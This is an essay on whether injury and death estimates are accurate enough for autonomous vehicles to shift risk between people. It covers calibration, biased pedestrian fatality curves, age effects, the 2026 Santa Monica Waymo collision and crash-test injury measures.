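# Are estimates of injury and death accurate enough for an AI to shift risk from one person to another?

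## What counts as an accurate harm estimate

A driverless car overtaking a cyclist can leave one metre of space or two. The extra metre makes the car less likely to hit the cyclist, but it also takes the car closer to the oncoming lane, which slightly raises the risk of a collision for someone driving the other way. Krügel (2024) uses nearly the same example in the dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, where a car chooses its distance from a bicycle lane, and points out that because road width is limited, the car often cannot lower one person's risk without affecting someone else's.

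Choices like this lower one person's risk of harm by raising another's. Human drivers make them all the time, mostly by instinct, but a machine has to calculate, and for that it needs estimates of how likely each person is to be hurt and how badly. Hospitals face a similar problem when a risk score helps decide which patient gets a scarce organ. Whether the estimates are good enough to justify shifting risk from one person to another depends partly on what "good enough" means. Accuracy has several parts, and an estimate can be accurate in one respect but not in another.

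### Lowering risk and shifting it

The car could also stay behind the cyclist until the oncoming lane is clear. That protects both the cyclist and the oncoming driver but delays the passenger. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, call safety situations "ethically straightforward" when all parties benefit from what the car does. They contrast these with everyday situations in which interests conflict, such as the case they put to 18 experts, where a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. That conflict involved traffic law and a passenger late for a meeting as well as risk, but the same distinction applies to decisions about risk alone.

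Lowering everyone's risk requires little accuracy in the estimates. If slowing down makes every possible collision less likely and none of them worse, total harm falls however severe the injuries are estimated to be. An engineer could be wrong by a factor of ten about how badly cyclists get hurt and still be right to slow the car down. But shifting risk from a cyclist to a driver leaves the driver worse off, so the engineer has to compare the cyclist's gain with the driver's loss, and an error about either can make a bad trade look like a good one.

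Manoeuvres that lower risk for some people without raising it for others may be rarer than they seem. Hard braking protects whoever is in front but can get the car hit from behind. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in an article also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, treat any manoeuvre in everyday traffic as a redistribution of risk. That seems too strong for a car slowing down on an empty road, but about right for overtaking.

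### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the harm it would cause. For traffic it helps to write the two factors out:

expected harm = probability of a collision × average harm if the collision happens

Estimates of collision probability depend on sensors and on predictions of where everyone will be in the next few seconds. Estimates of harm given a collision come from crash records and injury biomechanics, the study of how physical forces injure the body. Collision probability can also rise while expected harm per collision falls. According to Krügel, some countries replace junctions with roundabouts and accept more collisions overall because the lower speeds make serious ones less likely. Engineers often use "risk" to mean collision probability alone, and a car that used this definition would treat hitting a lorry and hitting a cyclist as equally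 bad.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in a million overtakes at one metre a car hits the cyclist five times and an oncoming car once, and that at two metres it hits the cyclist twice and an oncoming car three times. Suppose also that 40% of the collisions with cyclists seriously injure the cyclist, and 30% of the collisions with oncoming cars seriously injure the oncoming driver. Moving from one metre to two then prevents 1.2 serious injuries to cyclists (3 × 0.4) and causes 0.6 to oncoming drivers (2 × 0.3), so it looks worthwhile. It still looks worthwhile if both true injury rates are half these figures, because the move then prevents 0.6 and causes 0.3. But if only the drivers' figure is wrong, and their true rate is 70%, the move causes 1.4 serious injuries and prevents 1.2.

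Vehicle design already includes sums of this kind. Krügel and Uhl describe patents from Google and Waymo, its successor in this field, in which the car compares actions by adding up such products of probability and magnitude. Another Google patent, on the car's position within its lane, allows the car to move away from a truck even if that means moving towards a small car. The patents don't specify who sets the magnitudes or how.

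*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner, the software that chooses a car's path, built around expected collision severity. The planner calculates severity separately for each road user, because a collision between a car and a cyclist is far worse for the cyclist. Two versions were compared across 683 simulated scenarios, one that counted only its own car's risk and one that also weighed other people's. The second version lowered every other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised its own car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. These percentages are changes in the planner's estimates, not in injuries, so the simulation could show an improvement even if the severity formula were wrong about cyclists.

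Not everyone accepts expected harm as the right thing to minimise. Krügel and Uhl ask whether a one-in-two chance that one person dies is better than a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against about 0.67), but they note that even a utilitarian need not choose on that basis. Many people also think it matters whether the car causes a death or only fails to prevent one. But anyone who gives some weight to the size of a risk needs to know how accurate the estimate is.

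### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of injury will be injured. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who suffer the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who was hurt than to a randomly chosen person who was not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

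The table below takes 100 invented people in similar crashes, 25 in each of four groups, and two models that fail in opposite ways.

| Group | Serious injuries | Observed frequency | Doubling model predicts | Averaging model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk (25 people) | 1 | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Lower middle (25) | 3 | 12% | 24% | 20% |
| Upper middle (25) | 6 | 24% | 48% | 20% |
| Highest risk (25) | 10 | 40% | 80% | 20% |
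| Everyone (100) | 20 | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The doubling model ranks the four groups correctly. Its c-statistic is 0.73, the highest possible for a model that distinguishes only these groups (chance within each group keeps it below 1). But the model predicts 40 serious injuries when there are 20. The c-statistic doesn't measure this error because it depends only on the order. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, its c-statistic would not change, but doctors following it would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

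*Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes how EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of death for heart surgery patients, became less accurate as patients and surgical practice changed, until its predicted mortality was more than double the observed mortality. Its developers had to revise it.

The averaging model has the opposite fault. It gives everyone a 20% risk of serious injury, and 20% of them do suffer one, so it is calibrated. But its c-statistic is 0.5, because it gives the same estimate to a person with a 4% risk and a person with a 40% risk.

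The two faults affect a shift of risk differently. The doubling model gives 8% for someone in the bottom group and 80% for someone in the top group. This preserves the true ratio of one to ten, so a car that used the model for both people could still identify which of them was more likely to be harmed. The averaging model removes this difference. Doubling becomes dangerous when an inflated estimate is compared with one that is not inflated, for instance when one model covers cyclists, another covers car occupants, and only one of the models overestimates the risk.

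A fixed cut-off creates the same problem. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with almost identical c-statistics, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, which overestimates risk, would select 206.

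### Averages, groups and one person

In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues define four increasingly strict levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate. Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too moderate overall. A model can be right on average and still too extreme, giving nearly 100% to people whose true risk is 75% and nearly 0% to people whose true risk is 25%. For shifting risk, this is worse than doubling every estimate, because it exaggerates the differences between people that the shift relies on. Moderate calibration requires that predictions match observed rates at every level of predicted risk, so that about 10% of people given a 10% risk have the outcome.

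Even a moderately calibrated model can be badly wrong about some groups, because moderate calibration only compares predicted and actual harm among people with the same score. Suppose a model gives 100 drivers a 20% risk of serious injury, and 20 of them are seriously injured. If those 20 include five of the 50 drivers under 70 and 15 of the 50 who are 70 or over, the model has overestimated the younger drivers' risk, which is 10%, and underestimated the older drivers' risk, which is 30%. A car that used this model to decide how much danger to move into the oncoming lane would underestimate the harm to older drivers. Checking subgroup calibration, meaning calibration within a group such as people 70 or over, would reveal the error, but it takes a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration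 curve. For drivers 70 or over, that would require data on 200 who were seriously injured in comparable crashes.

Strong calibration, the strictest level, requires predicted risk to match the actual frequency for every possible combination of the characteristics in the model. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopic. Even a model that achieved it would not give one person's own risk. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, define an individual's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people with the same values on the model's predictors, so changing the predictors changes the comparison group and the risk. For example, a 74-year-old woman driving a small car with her seat belt on could be grouped by age, sex, belt use, car size or any combination of these, and each grouping gives a different frequency. Barreñada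 and colleagues conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. Someone who rejects that metaphysical claim can still accept that nobody can check a probability against a single outcome.

### Chance, limited data and unseen differences

In the earlier example, a model gives each of 100 drivers a 20% chance of serious injury, and 20 of them suffer one. The model is equally well calibrated in two very different cases. Every driver could really have faced a 20% risk, with chance determining which 20 were injured. Or 20 drivers could have had bones so brittle that the crash was bound to injure them, while the other 80 were never in danger.

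Statisticians call chance in the outcome *aleatory* uncertainty and lack of knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty. The border between them can move. Brittle bones, for example, count as chance until someone measures bone density. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine-learning classifiers, notes that extra measurements can reduce uncertainty usually thought irreducible. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the border as the analyst's decision about where to stop refining a model. So it is worth distinguishing pure chance from differences between people that the model leaves out, even though both look like noise in the data.

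Limited data is a separate problem, because a model built on a different sample of the same size would give somewhat different risks. An uncertainty interval shows the range of values consistent with the data. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury. The CRASH model estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Intervals are wider for people with rare combinations of characteristics, because the data include few people like them. Intervals also usually leave out the effect of the modeller's choices, even though models that perform equally well overall can give the same patient very different risks.

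Chance on its own is a weak objection to shifting risk. If the probabilities are right, the shifts reduce harm over many cases, even though some turn out badly. Limited data is a reason to collect more, or to hold off when the gain is small compared with the uncertainty interval. Unseen differences between people are harder to deal with, because more records of the same kind only make the average more precise. The problem grows when a minority of people are far more vulnerable than the rest. A car that cannot tell frail drivers from sturdy ones may still minimise injuries by using the average, provided the drivers it meets resemble those in the records. That condition fails on a road out of a retirement village, where more of the drivers are frail.

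### Measuring how badly someone is hurt

Comparing predictions with outcomes requires a common measure of injury. Most crash research uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which dates from 1971 and belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM). AAAM's *About AIS* describes the scale as anatomical and based on expert consensus. It rates each injury, by body region, as minor (1), moderate (2), serious (3), severe (4), critical (5) or unsurvivable (6). A person's highest rating is their maximum AIS (MAIS). MAIS3+ means that the worst injury is rated 3 or higher, which the European Commission gives as a common definition of a serious road injury.

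AIS scores are ranks. An injury rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying a probability by an AIS score does not give expected harm in any clear unit. Injuries with the same score can also carry different risks of death, since the score reflects permanent impairment and length of treatment as well as the threat to life. MAIS3+ avoids the arithmetic by turning injury into a yes-or-no event, which a calibration check needs. But it counts a driver whose worst injury is a 3 the same as a driver whose worst injury is a 5, so a car could reduce the number of MAIS3+ injuries while increasing the number of deaths.

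The outcome data also have gaps. EU member states committed in 2017 to collecting MAIS3+ figures. In *Serious injury data*, a presentation for the European Commission, Whitten (2025) rates these as the most accurate data on serious injuries and reports that just over half of member states supply them every year. Some countries correct police figures using hospital samples, so their "observed" number is itself an estimate.

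Three questions therefore apply to any harm estimate, whether for a pedestrian struck at 50 km/h or a patient waiting for a liver. Did the model predict a collision, a serious injury or a death, and for which group of people? How closely did the predictions match what happened, on average and within the groups that stand to gain or lose? Could the error change who bears the risk? In the overtaking example, doubling both injury figures did not change the car's position on the road, but raising only the driver's figure, from 30% to 70%, moved the car back towards the cyclist.

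## Pedestrian deaths and impact speed

An injury risk curve converts a physical measurement of a crash into the probability of an injury. The best-known curve gives the risk that a pedestrian dies when the front of a car hits them at a given speed. Road authorities use it to set speed limits, and engineers use it to estimate how many lives automatic braking could save. A self-driving car would also need it to compare the danger to a pedestrian with the danger to someone else.

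For decades, published curves greatly overstated the risk that a pedestrian hit at a given speed would die. Rosén, Stigson and Sander (2011), in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, traced the error to crash data with a large bias towards severe and fatal injuries, which every paper written before 2000 had used. All the studies they reviewed still found that the risk rises with speed. According to Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, early studies put the risk of death at 60 km/h at around 80–90%, while Rosén and colleagues put it at about 20%.

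### How 20% became 80%

Suppose cars in some region hit 1,000 pedestrians at 60 km/h and 200 of them die, so the true risk of death is 20%. Police investigate every death, so all 200 are on file, but many of the 800 survivors have only bruises and nobody writes a report. If a researcher finds records for 50 survivors, the sample contains 250 people, of whom 200 died, and the risk appears to be 80%.

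Deaths entered this sample 16 times as often as survivals. The true odds of death, meaning the number of deaths for each survival, are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and the odds in the sample are 200 to 50, or 4. Outcome-based sampling always multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two sampling rates. The ratio is 16 in this example because that turns 20% into 80%, but the real ratio must have varied from one dataset to the next.

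Researchers can correct for this by giving each survivor in the sample more weight. If each of the 50 counts as 16 people, they represent all 800 survivors and the estimated risk returns to 20%. But the researchers have to know from another source how many pedestrians survived.

Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, start from a curve that they had corrected in this way. It covers 490 crashes, 36 of them fatal, from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), whose investigators go to the scene. After weighting the crashes against national statistics, they obtained this formula, with speed in km/h:

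probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090 × speed))

The table sets that curve beside the one the same formula gives if deaths enter the sample 16 times too often.

| Impact speed | Corrected risk of death | Risk with deaths oversampled 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5% | 19% |
| 50 km/h | 8% | 59% |
| 60 km/h | 18% | 78% |
| 80 km/h | 57% | 96% |

The right-hand column resembles early published estimates of the risk of death, which ranged from 40% to 90% at 50 km/h, according to Rosén and Sander. The oversampling shifts the whole curve about 31 km/h to the left without changing its slope.

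Both columns rank crashes in the same order, so a c-statistic would not have revealed the error. The error still distorts choices, because it changes which speed reduction appears to save the most lives. On the corrected curve, slowing an impact from 80 to 60 km/h prevents 39 deaths for every 100 pedestrians hit, while slowing one from 50 to 30 km/h prevents 7. On the biased curve the figures are 17 and 40. If equal numbers of pedestrians were hit at 80 and 50 km/h, a road authority that relied on the biased curve and could afford only one of these improvements would choose the wrong one. Rosén and Sander similarly note that the old results hid the benefit of braking from 80 to 60 km/h by making impacts above 60 look practically unsurvivable. They don't take the correction as a reason to drive faster in towns, since the risk of death is still about five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30.

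### Why current curves still disagree

Risk curves are easy to compare by the speed at which the risk of death reaches 10%. Hussain and colleagues pooled 15 studies of pedestrian deaths from six countries. Tefft (2013), in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, analysed American crashes from 1994 to 1998. Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 and also cite a speed of 56 km/h for German data.

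| Curve | Crashes | 10% risk of death | 50% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues | 15 studies, mostly unweighted | 37 km/h | 59 km/h |
| Tefft | US, 1994–1998, weighted | 38.8 km/h | 65.3 km/h |
| Monfort and Mueller | US, 2015–2022, weighted | 50.3 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| Rosén and Sander | Germany, 1999–2007, weighted | 52 km/h | 77 km/h |
| German data, as Monfort and Mueller cite them | Germany, several studies | 56 km/h | – |

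At 50 km/h, Hussain and colleagues give a 29% risk of death, while Rosén and Sander's formula gives 8%. A car that switched from the German curve to the pooled one would treat a collision with a pedestrian at that speed as about three and a half times as deadly. If its estimate of the danger to its own passengers stayed the same, it could easily start making different choices.

Weighting explains part of the disagreement. Of the 15 studies of deaths that Hussain and colleagues pooled, 11 didn't correct for oversampling. They doubt that this matters much, because the odds of death rose by 9.4% for each extra km/h in the weighted studies, close to the 10.7% in the full analysis. But that comparison tests only the slope of the curve, and oversampling deaths moves the curve sideways without changing its slope, so the comparison couldn't have detected the error that Rosén and colleagues describe.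 Hussain and colleagues make a better objection to weighting: national statistics record how many pedestrians die but not how fast the cars were going, so weights that are right overall could be wrong at particular speeds.

The results of the newest American study depend heavily on how it weights crashes. Monfort and Mueller, who work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, combined 149 crashes from Michigan with 53 from California, New Jersey and Texas. The Michigan database oversamples severe crashes by design. In the raw data, 113 of the 202 pedestrians (56%) had MAIS3+ injuries (serious or worse), but after weighting the share is 25%. The 54 pedestrians whose worst injury was rated 4 or 5 count as only 5.4 people, while the 20 with an injury rated 6 (unsurvivable) count as 22. It is hard to see why the databases would contain ten times too many pedestrians with injuries rated 4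 or 5 and slightly too few with injuries rated 6. The difference may come from the conversion of police severity codes into injury scores, which the weights depend on.

#### Vehicle height

American cars, and especially pickups, have tall fronts. Monfort and Mueller measured the height of the bonnet's leading edge, where the front of the vehicle turns into the bonnet, and found a median of 75 cm for cars in their sample and 109 cm for pickups. A tall front strikes an adult above the centre of gravity, so it hits the torso directly and is more likely to throw the person forward, where the vehicle can run them over.

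The estimated probability of a serious or fatal injury was 29% for the median car and 60% for the median pickup. The estimated probability of death rose from 2.7% to 12%, but there were too few data to rule out chance. Height mattered little in slow collisions. At 24 km/h, the risk of serious injury was 9.4% for the car and 11% for the pickup, but at 56 km/h it was 52% and 91%.

When Monfort and Mueller drew a separate curve for vehicles as low as the median car, it came close to the German curve, whose sample was 87% cars. This is decent evidence that vehicle height explains much of the difference between the two countries. It doesn't explain why Tefft's curve reaches 10% at a speed 11.5 km/h lower than the newer one, because vehicles have grown since the 1990s and pedestrians should now be at greater risk. Monfort and Mueller found this unexpected and suggest as an explanation that Tefft's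 sample had more pickups (13% against 8%) and included cargo vans. Better emergency care may also have lowered the risk of death. Hussain and colleagues raise this as a possible reason why recent studies find a weaker effect of speed.

Developers of driverless cars face the same shortage of American data. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions*, a study by Schubert, Babisch and colleagues with co-authors from Waymo, based its pedestrian injury models on German crash data from GIDAS because nobody is systematically investigating pedestrian collisions in the United States. German data can still inform an American model if the model accounts for vehicle shape.

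#### Errors in the estimated speed

GIDAS investigators usually estimate a car's impact speed from how hard it braked and the distance it took to stop, using speed = √(2 × deceleration × distance). Typical errors of 10% in both quantities produce a typical error of about 7% in the speed. The error is larger when there are no brake marks. Rosén and Sander put the typical error across the database at no more than 15% of the true speed.

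A consistent error in estimating impact speed, such as always estimating too high, would shift the risk-of-death curve sideways. A comparison with older studies showed no sign of such an error. The median speed in fatal GIDAS crashes was 57 km/h, and older Australian and British investigations had found medians between 50 and 60 km/h, though all three sets of estimates could share the same bias.

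Random errors in the speeds flatten the curve instead. Slow crashes are more common than fast ones, so the crashes recorded at 80 km/h include more that happened at 70 than at 90, and the recorded risk of death at 80 km/h is too low. To measure this effect, Rosén and Sander added more random error to the speeds, saw how the curve changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. They concluded that their curve was reliable up to about 50 km/h and somewhat too low above that. They based the amount of error they assumed mainly on their own experience, not on checks of reconstructions against known speeds, so the correction is rough. It is also far too small to explain why estimates of the risk at 50 km/h range from 8% to 29%.

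### A man of 20 and a man of 80

So far the curves describe an average pedestrian. Monfort and Mueller also published formulas that take account of age and sex, and their formula for serious or fatal injury (MAIS3+ or death) makes it possible to compare two people in the same collision. The journal article has the same coefficients as the 2024 preprint. It starts from a score:

score = −0.460 + 0.091 × S + 0.039 × H − 0.119 × M + 0.029 × A + 0.002 × S × H

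S is the impact speed minus 42.79 km/h, H is the height of the vehicle's front minus 85.25 cm, A is the pedestrian's age minus 42.42 years, and M is the pedestrian's sex (1 for a man, 0 for a woman) minus 0.59. The subtracted numbers are the sample averages. The probability of injury is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Take a man hit at 40 km/h by a car with a front 75 cm high.

| Part of the score | Age 20 | Age 80 |
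|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.460 | −0.460 |
| Speed | −0.254 | −0.254 |
| Front height | −0.400 | −0.400 |
| Sex | −0.049 | −0.049 |
| Speed and height combined | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Age | −0.650 | +1.090 |
| Total | −1.76 | −0.02 |
| Probability of serious or fatal injury | 15% | 50% |

The difference in age alone raises the risk of death from about 15% to about 50%. A car that ignored age would estimate the risk at about 25% for both men, which is the formula's result at the average age of 42. That is too high for the younger man and too low for the older one. Replacing the car with a pickup whose front is 109 cm high raises the younger man's risk to 35%, about the same as the formula gives for a man 40 years older who is hit by the car.

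The formula is more reliable here than the article's text. With everything else at the average, it gives a risk of 55% at 50 km/h and 33% at 40 km/h, while the text gives 62% and 37%. The article also reports that its curve reaches 50% only at 49 km/h, which fits the formula better.

The size of the age effect is uncertain. The odds of serious injury rise by about 3% with each year of age, which makes the 80-year-old's odds 5.7 times the 20-year-old's. But the 95% interval for the yearly increase runs from 1% to 6%, which over 60 years compounds to an increase of anywhere from 1.8-fold to 33-fold. If the risk at the average age stays at 25%, the lower end gives the 20-year-old a risk of 21% and the 80-year-old a risk of 32%, while the upper end gives them 8% and 75%.

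Suppose a car could shift some chance of being hit from the older man to the younger. On the central estimate, this would reduce expected serious injuries if the increase in the younger man's chance were less than 3.4 times the decrease in the older man's. At the ends of the interval, that limit is about 1.6 times and about 9 times. The study supports the claim that the older man is more vulnerable, but it does little to show how much extra danger to the younger man would be worth accepting. Whether the law should let a car use age at all is a separate question.

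Tefft also found that, at any given speed, a 70-year-old had about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit 11.8 mph (19 km/h) faster. In Monfort and Mueller's formula for deaths, the same 40-year difference is equivalent to only about 10 km/h, although their estimate of the effect of age on deaths is too imprecise to exclude Tefft's figure. The two studies, both weighted and from the same country, therefore agree that the risk of death rises with age, but their estimates of how much differ by a factor of about two.

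Age is also a crude measure of frailty. The formula gives every 80-year-old man in the same collision a 50% risk, whether he runs marathons or has osteoporosis. Laboratory injury measures are one way to study what it leaves out. The formula also doesn't cover children. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16 because a bonnet that hits an adult's hip may hit a child's chest or head. The formula would give a nine-year-old a lower risk than a 20-year-old, because its risk estimate always rises with age.

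### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m. the car was driving away empty at 17 mph after dropping off a passenger at the school. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, passed in front of it and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

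The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. For an average adult and an average vehicle, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 9% risk of serious injury at 14 mph and 3% at 6 mph, but it can't be used to calculate the risk to a nine-year-old.

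Braking lowered the girl's risk without, as far as is known, shifting it to anyone else. The car had no passengers to throw forward, and the NTSB did not mention a vehicle close behind. Hitting her at 6 mph was better than hitting her at 14 mph, whatever the exact injury curve for children. Swerving left would have sent the car towards people in the queue, so judging that manoeuvre would have required estimates of both her risk and theirs.

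#### Waymo's model of a human driver

The 14 mph figure depends on a different kind of estimate, an estimate of what a human driver would have done. Waymo's model, NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), simulates a human response to a situation the Waymo car faced, from the moment the danger appears.

The simulated driver's response time starts when events become surprising, for instance when a child appears where the driver expected a clear road, according to The Robot Report. Waymo's researchers fitted this response time to real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and they can adjust it to represent people who respond faster or slower. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how it shortens when a conflict develops more abruptly. The simulated driver then brakes, and the deceleration increases at a constant rate up to a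 maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models. The simulated driver can also steer.

At these distances, a small difference in response time can change the impact speed a lot. If both drivers brake at a steady 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, starting a quarter of a second later raises the impact speed from 6 mph to 14 mph. Attentive people easily differ by that much, so Waymo's post would be more informative if it gave a range around the 14 mph figure.

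NIEON is a demanding standard for consistency and attention. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe it as a consistently performing, always-attentive driver who does not exist in the human population. They simulated 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced it by 84%. The researchers worked for Waymo and the sample is small, but matching such a driver would be an improvement on most human driving in an emergency.

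#### What the model leaves out

NIEON starts with whatever speed and position the Waymo car had when the conflict began, so in Santa Monica the imaginary human was also doing 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school. Philip Koopman is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that NIEON's starting point misses the main question, which is whether the car should have been more cautious before the girl became visible. He points out that a child stepping out from between vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

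A rough calculation supports him. Over a fixed distance, steady braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 253 (289 − 36), and the square of 15 is only 225. So if the Waymo had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, and had braked just as hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her. The margin is small and Waymo's speeds are approximate, but the extra 2 mph may have mattered more than the difference in reactions that the company emphasised.

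Waymo's researchers acknowledge this limit of the model. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict, for example by slowing down where parked vehicles block the view, from avoiding a collision once the conflict exists, and they built NIEON to measure only the second. The company goes beyond that purpose when it uses the model's output to show how a careful human would have fared in the whole episode.

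In the car's favor, Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher, notes in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos obey the speed limit, unlike many people driving in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. Many human drivers might well have been driving faster than 17 mph on that street, so the Waymo may have done better than a typical driver and worse than a careful one. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told Axios that Waymo should release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged.

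Waymo (2026) has since announced ReD, a newer model developed with TU Delft. The company says ReD can represent how a competent driver anticipates danger and avoids getting into a conflict. Running it on the car's approach to the school would address Koopman's objection more directly than the 14 mph figure does.

Two federal investigations of the crash still had no published conclusions in early December 2026. NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, opened one on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, how the system should behave in and around school zones, including its adherence to speed limits, and what Waymo did after the impact. The document places the girl behind a double-parked SUV and mentions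 other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The NTSB, which is conducting the other investigation, still lists the crash as an ongoing case in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* and has not determined a probable cause. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported a separate NHTSA inquiry into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses.

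## Crash-test injury measures and differences between bodies

Crash records show who was hurt, but not how much force each person's body could have withstood. Laboratories can measure this on donated bodies, and engineers use the results to interpret readings from crash-test dummies. A car that shifts risk to people in an oncoming car needs these estimates for them. The experiments also give the most direct evidence of how much people of the same age and size differ in the force they can withstand.

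### How laboratories make a risk curve

Researchers fix a bone or a whole body to a machine or sled, apply a measured load and look for fractures. Many tests show only whether the load exceeded the bone's breaking point. If a bone stays intact under 5,000 newtons (N), about the weight of half a tonne, its breaking point is above that. If it breaks under a blow that peaks at 5,000 N and no sensor recorded the moment of fracture, its breaking point is below that. Statisticians call these results *censored*.

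Leaving out the survivors would make people look too fragile, because the bones that outlast the machine tend to be the strong ones. Survival regression, which medical statisticians use to study time until death, can include them. In injury research, force takes the place of time. The analyst assumes a general form for the distribution of breaking points, often the Weibull distribution:

probability of fracture = 1 − e^(−(force / scale)^shape)

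The scale is the force below which 63% of bones break. The higher the shape, the more tightly the breaking points cluster. A computer finds the scale and shape that make the observed results most probable. For a bone that broke at exactly 4,000 N, it uses the curve's probability density at that force. For a bone that survived 5,000 N, it uses the probability of surviving that force.

The samples are small, usually 10 to 30 tests, according to Banerjee, Choi and colleagues (2020) in *Uncertainty Evaluations for Risk Assessment in Impact Injuries*. They drew thousands of smaller samples from a set of 37 side-impact tests and checked how much of the curve from all 37 fell within each sample's 95% interval. With ten tests, the intervals covered 74% to 90% of the curve's length on average, depending on which measurement the curve used to predict injury. Published intervals from very small samples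 are therefore probably too narrow.

A dummy's metal skeleton doesn't break, so researchers have to link its sensor readings to human injuries. They usually repeat each experiment on human bodies with a dummy under the same conditions, then assign the dummy's reading to every body in that group. If seven bodies went through the same sled test and three had serious injuries, the analyst enters the dummy's reading seven times and marks three of the entries as injuries. Some experiments have no matching dummy test, and Wang and Hu (2025), who work for a dummy manufacturer, filled such gaps with computer simulations of the dummy.

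Different ways of adjusting for age can give very different injury risk curves. Yoganandan, Banerjee and Pintar (2015), in *Age-Infusion Approach to Derive Injury Risk Curves for Dummies*, used two methods to make a curve for a 40-year-old from the same side-impact tests on bodies aged 27 to 86. With the usual method, the risk of serious chest injury reached 50% when the dummy's spine accelerated at 61 g (61 times the acceleration of gravity). With their own method, which adjusts each dummy reading for the age of the body paired with it, the risk reached 50% at 97 g.

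### The Head Injury Criterion

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) combines how hard a crash accelerates the head with how long the acceleration lasts. The version now in use considers intervals of up to 15 milliseconds:

HIC = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × [average of a(t) between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

Here a(t) is the head's acceleration in g at time t, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the interval in seconds. A computer tries every interval and keeps the highest result. A steady 100 g for 7 milliseconds gives 0.007 × 100^2.5, which is 700. Doubling the duration would double the result, as long as the duration stayed within 15 milliseconds, but doubling the acceleration would multiply the result by 5.7.

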